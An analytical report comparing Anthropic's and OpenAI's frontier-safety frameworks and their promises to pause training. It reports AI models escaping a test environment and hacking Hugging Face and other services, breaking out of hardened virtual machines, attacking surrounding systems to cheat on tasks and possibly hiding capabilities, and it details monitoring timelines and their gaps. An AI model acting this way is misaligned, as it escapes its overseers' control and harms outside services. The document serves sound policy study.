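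Nobody can know at the start of a training run whether it will produce an ASL-3 model, so Anthropic explained that "before we first train ASL-3 models" meant before it continued training past the point where the ASL-3 tests gave a warning. It could start a run without ASL-3 security, as long as the security was ready when the model came close to needing it. Test results therefore triggered the duty, although its wording suggested that it applied before training. Before a run, Anthropic planned only an internal forecast of the model's capabilities and a safety review, for which it set no standard.

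### Fourfold tests and a sixfold buffer

Anthropic wanted to catch a model before it became dangerous, but good tests take time, and training continues during them unless someone pauses it. The company promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also promised to test every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools.

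Anthropic intended the tests to give an early warning. It aimed for a buffer large enough that a model would become dangerous only at six times the effective compute that first triggered a warning.

Suppose the warning comes at 1 unit of effective compute and the danger begins at 6. A model tested at 0.9 units gives no warning, and its next test is due at

4 × 0.9 = 3.6 units.

This time the test gives a warning while the model is still well below 6 units. In the worst case, the model is just under 1 unit at one test and just under 4 at the next, so it can still grow by a factor of 1.5 before it becomes dangerous. If the run took 40 days to reach 4 units at a constant rate, it would reach 6 on day 60, which gives the testers about 20 days. With an eightfold interval, the model tested at 0.9 units would not have been tested again until 7.2, when it was already dangerous.

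What Anthropic did after a warning would depend on how prepared it was and how far the model had gone:

- If the containment measures for the next level were ready, it would activate them and continue training.
- If they were not ready, it would pause and investigate whether the warning was justified.
- If the test had been too cautious, it would design a better one, update the policy and resume.
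- If the model really was close to the next level, it would not resume until it had defined that level and put the containment measures in place.
- If the model had already passed the next level, it would immediately lock down the weights, and senior staff, including the chief executive, would decide whether to delete them.

Anthropic had a separate procedure for a model already on sale that turned out to be more capable than tests had shown. The company would stop offering the model to new customers and check whether existing uses amounted to an emergency.

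These rules were demanding because the company had to pause before arguing about the danger. But Anthropic alone decided whether a test had been too cautious, and it could change the policy without the agreement of a regulator or any other outsider. Its board had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company's mission.

### How the arithmetic could fail

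The scheme depends on elicitation, which means bringing out as much of a model's ability as possible during a test. Suppose the testers use weak prompts and the warning comes at 2 units instead of 1. A test at 1.9 units then produces no warning, and by the next test, at 7.6, the model is already dangerous. If poor elicitation delays the warning by a factor of *d*, the first test to produce a warning can come as late as 4*d* units. The scheme fails once *d* is more than 1.5, because 4*d* is then more than 6.

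That is a narrow margin. Anthropic later made an informal estimate that post-training improvements were equivalent to about a threefold increase in effective compute each year. At that rate, testing methods four and a half months out of date would use up the whole margin. In an October 2024 review that is still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts, but it thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low.

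Sudden jumps in ability are harder to guard against. If a model abruptly learns to help design a pathogen at 3 units, even skilled testers who test at 0.9 and 3.6 units will not detect the ability when it appears. Anthropic also could not confirm that danger began at 6 units, because it had never trained a model that dangerous. In the same review, it acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer and had instead relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered this acceptable while abilities were improving smoothly.

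In version 1.0, Anthropic itself raised three problems with testing a model's abilities. Tests in the middle of a run can miss abilities that appear only after post-training, so Anthropic promised to do some fine-tuning just for these tests. Safety training can also hide an ability if the model refuses to answer a dangerous question that it could have answered. A more advanced model might deliberately conceal what it can do.

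The fourfold rule has also become weaker as reinforcement learning has grown. Anthropic suggested measuring effective compute by the model's loss, which misses most of what reinforcement learning adds. The rule would therefore have detected less of the progress, and the company would have had to rely more on the tests it ran every three months.

### From fixed tests to an argued case

Anthropic replaced the policy with version 2.0 in October 2024 and revised it twice the following spring. In version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), ASL refers to sets of safeguards rather than to models, and capability thresholds determine when a model needs them.

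The bigger change was how Anthropic would decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Staff had to make a written case that the model was still far enough below it, rather than rely on fixed tests. They had to identify the most likely ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe, show through tests that it lacked the necessary skills, and show that a realistic attacker could not bring those skills out. They also had to test versions without safety training, since an attacker might steal the weights or get around the model's refusals.

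If Anthropic could not make the case that a model was below the threshold, it would treat the model as though it had crossed it. This was an improvement because uncertainty now led to more protection, whereas under version 1.0 a model stayed at its level until testing produced a warning sign.

However, the change would make it harder for outsiders to tell whether the company had kept its promise. Before the change, they could ask whether a model had passed a named test, but afterwards an argued case was enough if it convinced the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy. Anthropic said it made the change because fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance.

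Anthropic also dropped the sixfold buffer, because it thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. It kept the fourfold interval as a trigger for a full assessment but extended the three-month interval to six months, because testing every three months had made staff rush, and one set of tests had still finished three days late. These reasons were reasonable, but without the buffer, passing one assessment no longer implied that a model would be safe until the next. A model tested at 0.9 units would still not be due for another assessment until 3.6, and the company would have no particular reason to think that 3.6 was safe. The Responsible Scaling Officer was allowed, but not required, to set a smaller interval for a model just below a threshold.

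Version 2.1, in March 2025, ended the commitment to define each new level's tests before training models at the level below it. Version 2.2, in May, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to prevent theft by employees with access to the systems that handle the weights. Anthropic reasoned that the biological threat depended on many people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that bypassed the model's refusals than from theft of the weights.

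That is plausible, but Anthropic relaxed the standard in the same month that it activated its ASL-3 safeguards and had to meet that standard. Promising to pause until security is good enough gives a company a reason to change what counts as good enough.

### The pretraining rule and the competitor clause

Version 2.2 still had a rule for stopping a training run. If Anthropic could not provide the ASL-3 security that one of its models needed, it would not train another model that was at least as capable. It would track the new model's effective compute during pretraining and pause when the new model matched the earlier one.

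Suppose the old model is at 10 units and Anthropic is training a successor that will reach 40. The successor can begin pretraining without ASL-3 security because it starts with no capabilities, but it has to pause at about 10 units. If better methods make training twice as efficient, the pause comes after half the computing that the old model used. Once the security is ready and Anthropic has established that it is sufficient, training can continue even if the safeguards for customers are unfinished.

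Anthropic also had to protect the old model in the meantime, for example by keeping its weights on an isolated network. If it could find no adequate temporary protection, it would delete them. But the pretraining rule did not cover the first model to cross a threshold, because it relied on comparison with an earlier model.

The main exception was a clause about competitors, in a footnote. Version 1.0 had allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. From version 2.0, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If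 it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

The promise to pause was therefore conditional for its last 16 months. But Anthropic began the same document by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund observe that many people thought the promise was binding and that Anthropic did not correct them.

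### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops the public commitment, the pretraining rule and the safety levels for future models. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections. It had also planned stronger security to protect the weights of more capable models from governments, but moved this to a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

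Anthropic's main argument was that pausing alone could leave the world less safe than continuing to train, because the risk of catastrophe depends on every frontier developer. If one company stops to build safeguards, the others can keep training without them, and the least careful companies then set the pace. The company that stopped also loses its ability to study the most advanced models and to influence how others use them. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not arisen yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

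In a post explaining the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) also gave three practical reasons. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, some safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND, a research organization, describes its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

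Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the future levels to be easy to meet, but it decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Anthropic may soon have found its old promise hard to keep. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that this was getting harder to rule out. The next threshold for automated research, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, required at least security against governments. If Anthropic had become unable to rule that out too, version 2.2 would have obliged it to act as though a model had crossed the threshold, which required security it did not have.

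### What Anthropic still promises

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. In it, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models.

To qualify, a model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI must be dramatically speeding up its own development. The second test requires progress at roughly twice the normal rate, with automation plausibly the main cause and further acceleration likely. If computing and better methods normally produce a ninefold improvement in a year, doubling the rate would produce two years' improvement in one, or 81-fold (9 × 9).

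In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, but it can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. For example, if its lead is four months and the safety work takes six, it can end the delay before finishing the work.

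In the second situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for its safety. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, because Anthropic would not be clearly ahead and its competitors would not all be careful. The company says it fears this situation most, and it is also when a pause would be hardest to keep. Anthropic also promises to try to match any competitor's better safeguard that it could adopt at a similar cost, but it would not necessarily delay anything to do so.

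Since version 3.1, Anthropic has stated explicitly that it may pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer, but the decision is entirely the company's.

The rewrite also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. They cover its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already reported on. In each report, the company must estimate the remaining risk and explain why it thinks the benefits justify it. If its justification depends heavily on competitors posing similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. At least 200 employees see the full text. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or if the trust asks them to.

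Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as firm commitments. One goal was to find ways around its biological weapons filters more effectively than all outside participants in its bug bounties combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company achieved this on 6 October, almost three months early. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company has since added a goal to propose policies on the speed of AI development as well as on the release of dangerous models.

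Version 3.4 does not require Anthropic to complete any particular step before it starts a training run. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" development decisions based on the company's risk assessments. Those decisions might include starting a run, but the policy does not require a separate approval for each run. The promises to delay could also prevent a run from starting if a highly capable model were imminent. Otherwise, the company can start the run and report on the risks later.

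The remaining promises may also be hard to enforce in court. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework, but Anthropic uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties. So a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy is probably not binding under that provision.

### Can a lone developer afford to pause?

According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, says its biggest change is the move away from an implied promise to pause. They also describe a second argument for the rewrite, which is that a company has a strong reason not to admit it has crossed a threshold if crossing it leads to a pause or very costly safeguards. When test results are as ambiguous as those for biology, the company could easily persuade itself that its model was still below the threshold.

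That is a good argument against relying on a company to judge its own thresholds, but a weaker defense of the new policy, under which Anthropic still judges its own risks. The new policy makes it easier for Anthropic to be candid about those risks, because it has less to lose by admitting to them, but it also weakens the response to them.

The collective-action argument is strongest against a long, unconditional pause, but Anthropic's promise had not been unconditional since 2024. Under the competitor clause, it could already go ahead if a rival did, as long as it publicly acknowledged the danger and pressed the government to act. As Williams and Freund point out, the old policy started with strong safeguards that the company could relax if competitors did not match them, while the new one starts with weaker safeguards that it will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it is clearly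 ahead. The risk of falling behind does not by itself explain why the starting point had to change.

A better explanation is that no company can meet the strictest security standard, so Anthropic would have had to keep invoking the exception in a footnote to justify each new model. Williams and Freund think it was better to drop the promise openly than to do this or to leave in place a promise it would not follow.

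The argument about rivals is also weaker for theft than for other dangers. If thieves steal one of the world's strongest models from Anthropic, they gain abilities they could not have got from a less advanced competitor, however poor its security, so poor security at a leading company adds directly to the total risk. A short pause to fix a known security problem could therefore make the world safer even if nobody else paused.

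Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the rewrite and became more positive. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. A pause would have been a credible signal of danger that might have prompted governments to act, while a report in which Anthropic acknowledges high risk and justifies going ahead will attract less attention. They value the new reports and roadmap, especially the information about internal models, though Anthropic largely evaluates its own work. The change troubles them less than it does others partly because they already doubted Anthropic would ever pause. That doubt gives little reason to trust either the old policy or the new one.

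They also argue that a company that believes only collective action can work should push harder for regulation. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that someone who builds a dangerous technology because others would do it less safely has an even greater duty to try to change that situation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has become more active on this since the summer. In September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to slow the rate at which their models improve. But the bill Anthropic was circulating in Congress in October was weaker than the main proposal already there.

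Zvi Mowshowitz rejects the strategy behind the policy, a "race to the top" in which Anthropic hopes its example will lead other companies to adopt better safety practices. He argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that a company at the front also encourages its rivals to build superintelligence faster. He considers Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think spreading them is worth the acceleration. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei agrees, but believes that the leader has more influence. This is their main disagreement, and the record is mixed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, but if Anthropic's example influenced them, its February rewrite could too.

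The most public attack came on 18 November 2026, just before Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, announced a joint statement in its press release *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The statement accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organizers also criticized the decision to drop the unilateral pause. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week, including Nobel laureates and winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor.

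Some of the signers are accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, so the statement is better evidence of distrust in Anthropic than of support for a pause. It also does not refute the argument about careless rivals. But distrust is a practical problem for a policy that lets the company decide for itself when to stop.

### Did the policy ever stop a training run?

Anthropic mentions no training pause in its account of what the policy achieved. It does credit the policy with making it build stronger safeguards, including filters that block dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. It had these ready when it activated ASL-3 in May 2025, at a cost it called reasonable.

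A promise to pause can succeed without causing a pause if it makes a company finish its safety work on time. That seems to be partly what happened with the filters. The security standard is less clearly a success, since Anthropic narrowed it that month. The promise was never tested against a standard Anthropic could not meet, because Anthropic withdrew the promise first.

Anthropic did announce delays on 30 November 2026, nine months after the rewrite. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company postponed the general release of its next model by six weeks to improve its filters against misuse, and limited its employees' use of a frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. The headline of Lotz's Axios report, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), mentions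 a training delay, but both measures restrict the use of a trained model.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose on the news. This is modest evidence that investors will tolerate some caution, but we can infer little from it about how they would react to an open-ended halt in training, which would affect every later model.

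After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. This is closer to a limit on training, because Anthropic's models help to build their successors. But the company can keep training during those two weeks with help from its older models. Amodei said the wait could become longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

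Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer of a 14-day wait almost laughably small. If AI needs six more generations of self-improvement to reach a critical level of ability, which he considers an optimistic assumption, the waits would add at most 84 days. That seems a fair criticism of the wait as a way to slow progress, though two weeks could still be useful for discovering that a new model is unsafe to use for research.

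In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But CyberScoop reports that he is open to legal limits on the computing power used for AI research, and more enthusiastic about a law that would block a company from training and deploying a new model until it has the safeguards to match. He suggests that a federal center could decide when a pause is warranted. This is close to what Anthropic promised in version 1.0, except that it would also apply to competitors, and Anthropic would no longer decide for itself whether it had to stop.

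## What does OpenAI's framework require during development, and why did it pause training in 2026?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the framework's highest danger level, and it calls for a halt only until the company has worked out what those safeguards should be. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks, at least as much because of a security incident as because of this rule. Anthropic, which had made a much more explicit promise to pause, has never reported doing so.

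### The first version

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded models from low to critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. In each area, a model received one grade for its abilities without protections, after testers had done their best to bring them out, and another for the risk that remained once the protections were working.

If the initial grade was high or critical, OpenAI had to strengthen its security against theft. It could release a model only if the remaining risk was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that risk was high or lower.

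OpenAI could therefore keep training a model with critical abilities. For example, if tests showed that a model could break into well-defended computers on its own, training could continue as long as isolation and monitoring brought the remaining risk down to high. Otherwise, OpenAI had to stop making the model more capable, though it could still work on making it safer. OpenAI also wanted dependable evidence that such a model would not begin a critically dangerous task unless someone explicitly told it to.

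The safeguards had to be ready "by the time we reach that risk level". To anticipate when that would happen, OpenAI promised to forecast risks and to test before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Anthropic tested at every fourfold increase in effective compute.

Early readers liked the framework's structure more than its thresholds. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz was very happy that the framework existed but found it vague in places and thought its critical thresholds were too high. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, praised the idea of tying development to test results and expressed hope that OpenAI would lower the thresholds in the final version.

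A model could count as critical under the cyber threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. Doing this to most of the world's software would not have been enough. A model could also qualify by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

### What changed in 2025

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It keeps only the top two capability levels from the first version, High and Critical. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical capability creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

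OpenAI also lowered its threshold for Critical cyber capability. To meet it, a model now has to be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" rather than in all software.

| | 2023 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| High capability | Stronger security; no release until the remaining risk is medium or lower | High-level security during development; sufficient safeguards before release |
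| Critical capability | No further capability work unless the remaining risk is high or lower | Sufficient safeguards during development; a halt until OpenAI has specified Critical-level standards |
| Tests during training | Whenever effective compute more than doubles | No fixed interval |
| Careless competitors | No exception | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, under conditions |

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for models with High capability, and during development for models with Critical capability. OpenAI must also protect a High model's weights while developing it. If the High capability is in cyberattacks, OpenAI needs safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself before using it on a large scale inside the company.

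An appendix lists the security practices that a High model requires, such as strict limits on access and continuous monitoring of logs. The framework has no matching list for Critical models. OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical model and expected to update the framework before it had one.

### Who decides, and what if a competitor is careless?

A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk or act without waiting for the group. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. The same people handle changes to the framework, so no outsider has to agree to them.

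The 2023 version also gave a Preparedness team the job of running tests and reporting on risks every month. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded this team in July, the month of the security incident. However, OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

The clause on competitors applies if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. Once OpenAI has rigorously confirmed this, it may lower its own requirements, but only if:

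- doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's clause requires it to keep better safeguards than the careless rival, which Anthropic's old exception did not require. The difference is small if the rival has almost no safeguards, because slightly better ones would satisfy the requirement. The first condition would constrain OpenAI more, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition. The company did not rely on the clause in any of its three main announcements about the events of August 2026.

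### Does the framework require a pause?

The 2023 version of OpenAI's framework barred the company from developing models rated critical after protections, but it did not promise that OpenAI would never build a model with critical abilities. Press accounts have made the commitment sound firmer. The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks* reported that OpenAI could not develop models rated critical, which is correct only for the rating after protections. The 2023 version mentions pausing as a "last resort", though a potentially necessary one.

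For each Critical capability, the 2025 version requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI can meet this requirement by deciding what the standard contains, without publishing it or getting anyone's approval. If it did so before a model reached the threshold, this halt would never happen.

A separate rule then requires a Critical model to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. Training can continue without a break if those safeguards are already working when the model crosses the threshold. If they take another six weeks to install, OpenAI would have to pause, because training without them would break the rule, even though the rule does not mention pausing. The length of the pause depends on what OpenAI considers sufficient.

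Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development of Astra, its next major model, until the right safeguards were in place. This fairly describes the likely effect, but the framework requires the safeguards, and development slows when they are late.

### From the break-in to the pause

The OpenAI models that escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also hacked four other services, Fortune reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Pachocki said OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated its abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

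OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume.

Astra had no part in the break-in, but it caused a second concern within weeks. On 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and extended monitoring to every use in which Astra acted as an agent, including training.

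Work that met the requirements continued. A strict reader could object that if Astra was already Critical, OpenAI should have stopped all development of it until the company had specified a Critical standard. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet found Astra to be Critical, and that the new controls were in effect the standard. Anthropic's 2025 policy would have settled whether to treat Astra as Critical, because it counted an uncertain case as a crossed threshold. OpenAI's framework has no such rule, although it calls for extra safeguards on a model the company forecasts will become Critical.

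On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed the larger pause. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other tasks were waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety and alignment research to move first.

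OpenAI paused training for two weeks in response to the break-in, and its framework has no rule about pausing after a security incident. The pause also covered models other than Astra, the only one OpenAI suspected of being Critical. So the framework explains some of the restrictions on Astra, but most of the pause was a decision OpenAI made outside the framework.

### The conditions for resuming

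OpenAI wanted better containment before training resumed. Any work that runs model-written code now needs a stronger sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can reach. The company also redesigned its networks so that breaking through one barrier does not give a model access to the internet or other internal systems. It removed shared services that a model might exploit and began using its own models to attack the defenses continuously. The strictest rules apply to Astra and all cyber-related work.

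Monitoring had to cover more of the research as well. OpenAI had concentrated on internal use of its frontier models and on its frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work, and had left some tool-using runs out. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. The system works in stages:

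1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token.
2. If they find something suspicious, they pass it to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs of theft, destruction or attempts to defeat safeguards.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces worrying activity.
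4. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

Even if everyone meets these targets, a model might have close to an hour between the first detection and the pause. A capable hacking agent could do considerable damage in that time, so the monitoring depends on the sandbox containing the model until the pause.

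OpenAI says that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, which is the compute a model uses to produce its outputs. The share for a whole training run is lower than the fifth of the machine that Constantin describes, because only part of the run is inference. Suppose a reinforcement learning run uses 10 million chip-hours, 6 million of them to generate the model's attempts at tasks and the rest to update its weights. Monitoring all the attempts would add 1.2 million chip-hours, or 12%, which is still expensive for something that does not make the model more capable.

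The last condition was evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. Before starting the largest run, OpenAI wanted to train and test on a smaller scale, see how the models behaved and check that the safeguards worked. It gave no pass mark for any of this, so an outsider could not have told whether the company had met its own conditions.

### The restart and Astra's release

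OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the pause. Four days later, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first Critical model. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

The evidence for the rating was strong. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra's training data might have included the answers, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. Astra also worked with experts to find a way to take over a computer when a well-protected browser opened a single file.

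OpenAI judged that its safeguards were now sufficient for release. In tests designed to trick the models, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test, modeled on the Hugging Face incident, gave each model very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This simulated result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because Astra may have recognized the test.

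OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. It had released the model as GPT-6 Astra by 26 October, when OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed an addendum to the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a launch.

### Could a rule before training have done the same?

OpenAI paused training because of a break-in and a test of an existing model, not because of a forecast. "For AI, you should expect the unexpected," said Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, which Constantin found striking from the person responsible for predicting what the models will do. If he can underestimate a model badly enough to leave it unmonitored, rules for containment and monitoring should not depend on a prediction that the model will be dangerous.

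The pause also came late in the models' development, during post-training, and OpenAI announced no halt to pretraining. This makes sense as a response to the break-in, because a model in pretraining does not yet run code or use tools. If a company had to meet a requirement only once, before pretraining, that work might have been long out of date by July. To help in this case, the requirement would have had to apply again before each large run of reinforcement learning.

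That is close to what OpenAI did with its largest run, which it held back until it had better security and more evidence of alignment. This made safeguards a condition of starting the run, or of continuing it if it had already begun. The timing is slightly unclear because OpenAI described the run as "planned" on 18 August but wrote on 1 September that it had "restarted" it. The hold applied to future versions of Astra, whose abilities nobody could test yet, and OpenAI acted on what it had learned from the current version.

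By the standard of the 2023 framework, OpenAI's safeguards were late, because they were supposed to be ready by the time a model became Critical. OpenAI instead spent the few weeks after it had the capability strengthening its defenses. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards it was already using for customers would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. It had protected its released products better than its own research, as one would expect when rules concentrate on release.

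The case offers some evidence that a company can withstand stopping alone for a few weeks. The pause was partial, other research continued, and Astra still reached customers that autumn. OpenAI nevertheless says that pausing puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes a post in which the company proposes shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show adequate safeguards before going further. The first threshold would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI does not specify its level.

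### Safety cases and a second pause

OpenAI's next step looked much more like a rule that applies before training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a standard OpenAI calls aspirational. A safety case is a reasoned argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

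The guidelines cover starting a run as well as continuing one, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The process would go roughly like this:

- The team responsible for the run writes the safety case, covering alignment training, containment and monitoring.
- Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in it and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The first team has to respond.
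- Senior leaders review the case, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run.
- If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time during the run, training pauses automatically.
- If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI begins a prepared procedure to pause every affected run.

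This would be a considerable improvement on the framework, under which the Safety Advisory Group can only advise. A single unconvinced reviewer could stop a run, and could draw on the dissenting report in deciding whether to do so. But all the reviewers work for OpenAI, and it is unclear whether a veto would bind the chief executive, who makes the final decision under the framework. The guidelines also don't cover pretraining. OpenAI was already applying them in September but expected to keep changing them.

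OpenAI also paused training again. On 29 September, the Chinese technology site DoNews reported that OpenAI had just suspended training of its latest models, after more reports of AI agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly (杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*). On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described resuming frontier training with stronger defenses. The company had built offline environments for training and testing, and used its strongest models to attack them. These models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet, which suggests that the earlier improvements had left serious gaps.

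OpenAI no longer gives its frontier models internet access during training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the safeguards for research, internal use and release together. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported that work stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model in training has reached the internet, and that staff can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. The main delay in responding to other alerts is therefore the time people take to decide. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that the company also monitors all internal use of its models with tools.

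### Has OpenAI revised the framework?

OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The new version is meant to combine the safeguards for training and release and to suit more capable models. OpenAI does not appear to have published it. The company was still working on a framework for its training practices in late September, and its safety news page listed no revised version between 7 October and 9 November.

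In 2025, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but the published document still had no Critical security standard when Astra reached that level. Most of the new requirements are in blog posts, which OpenAI can change more easily than a formal policy. The posts do not clearly state what happens if OpenAI fails to follow the requirements.

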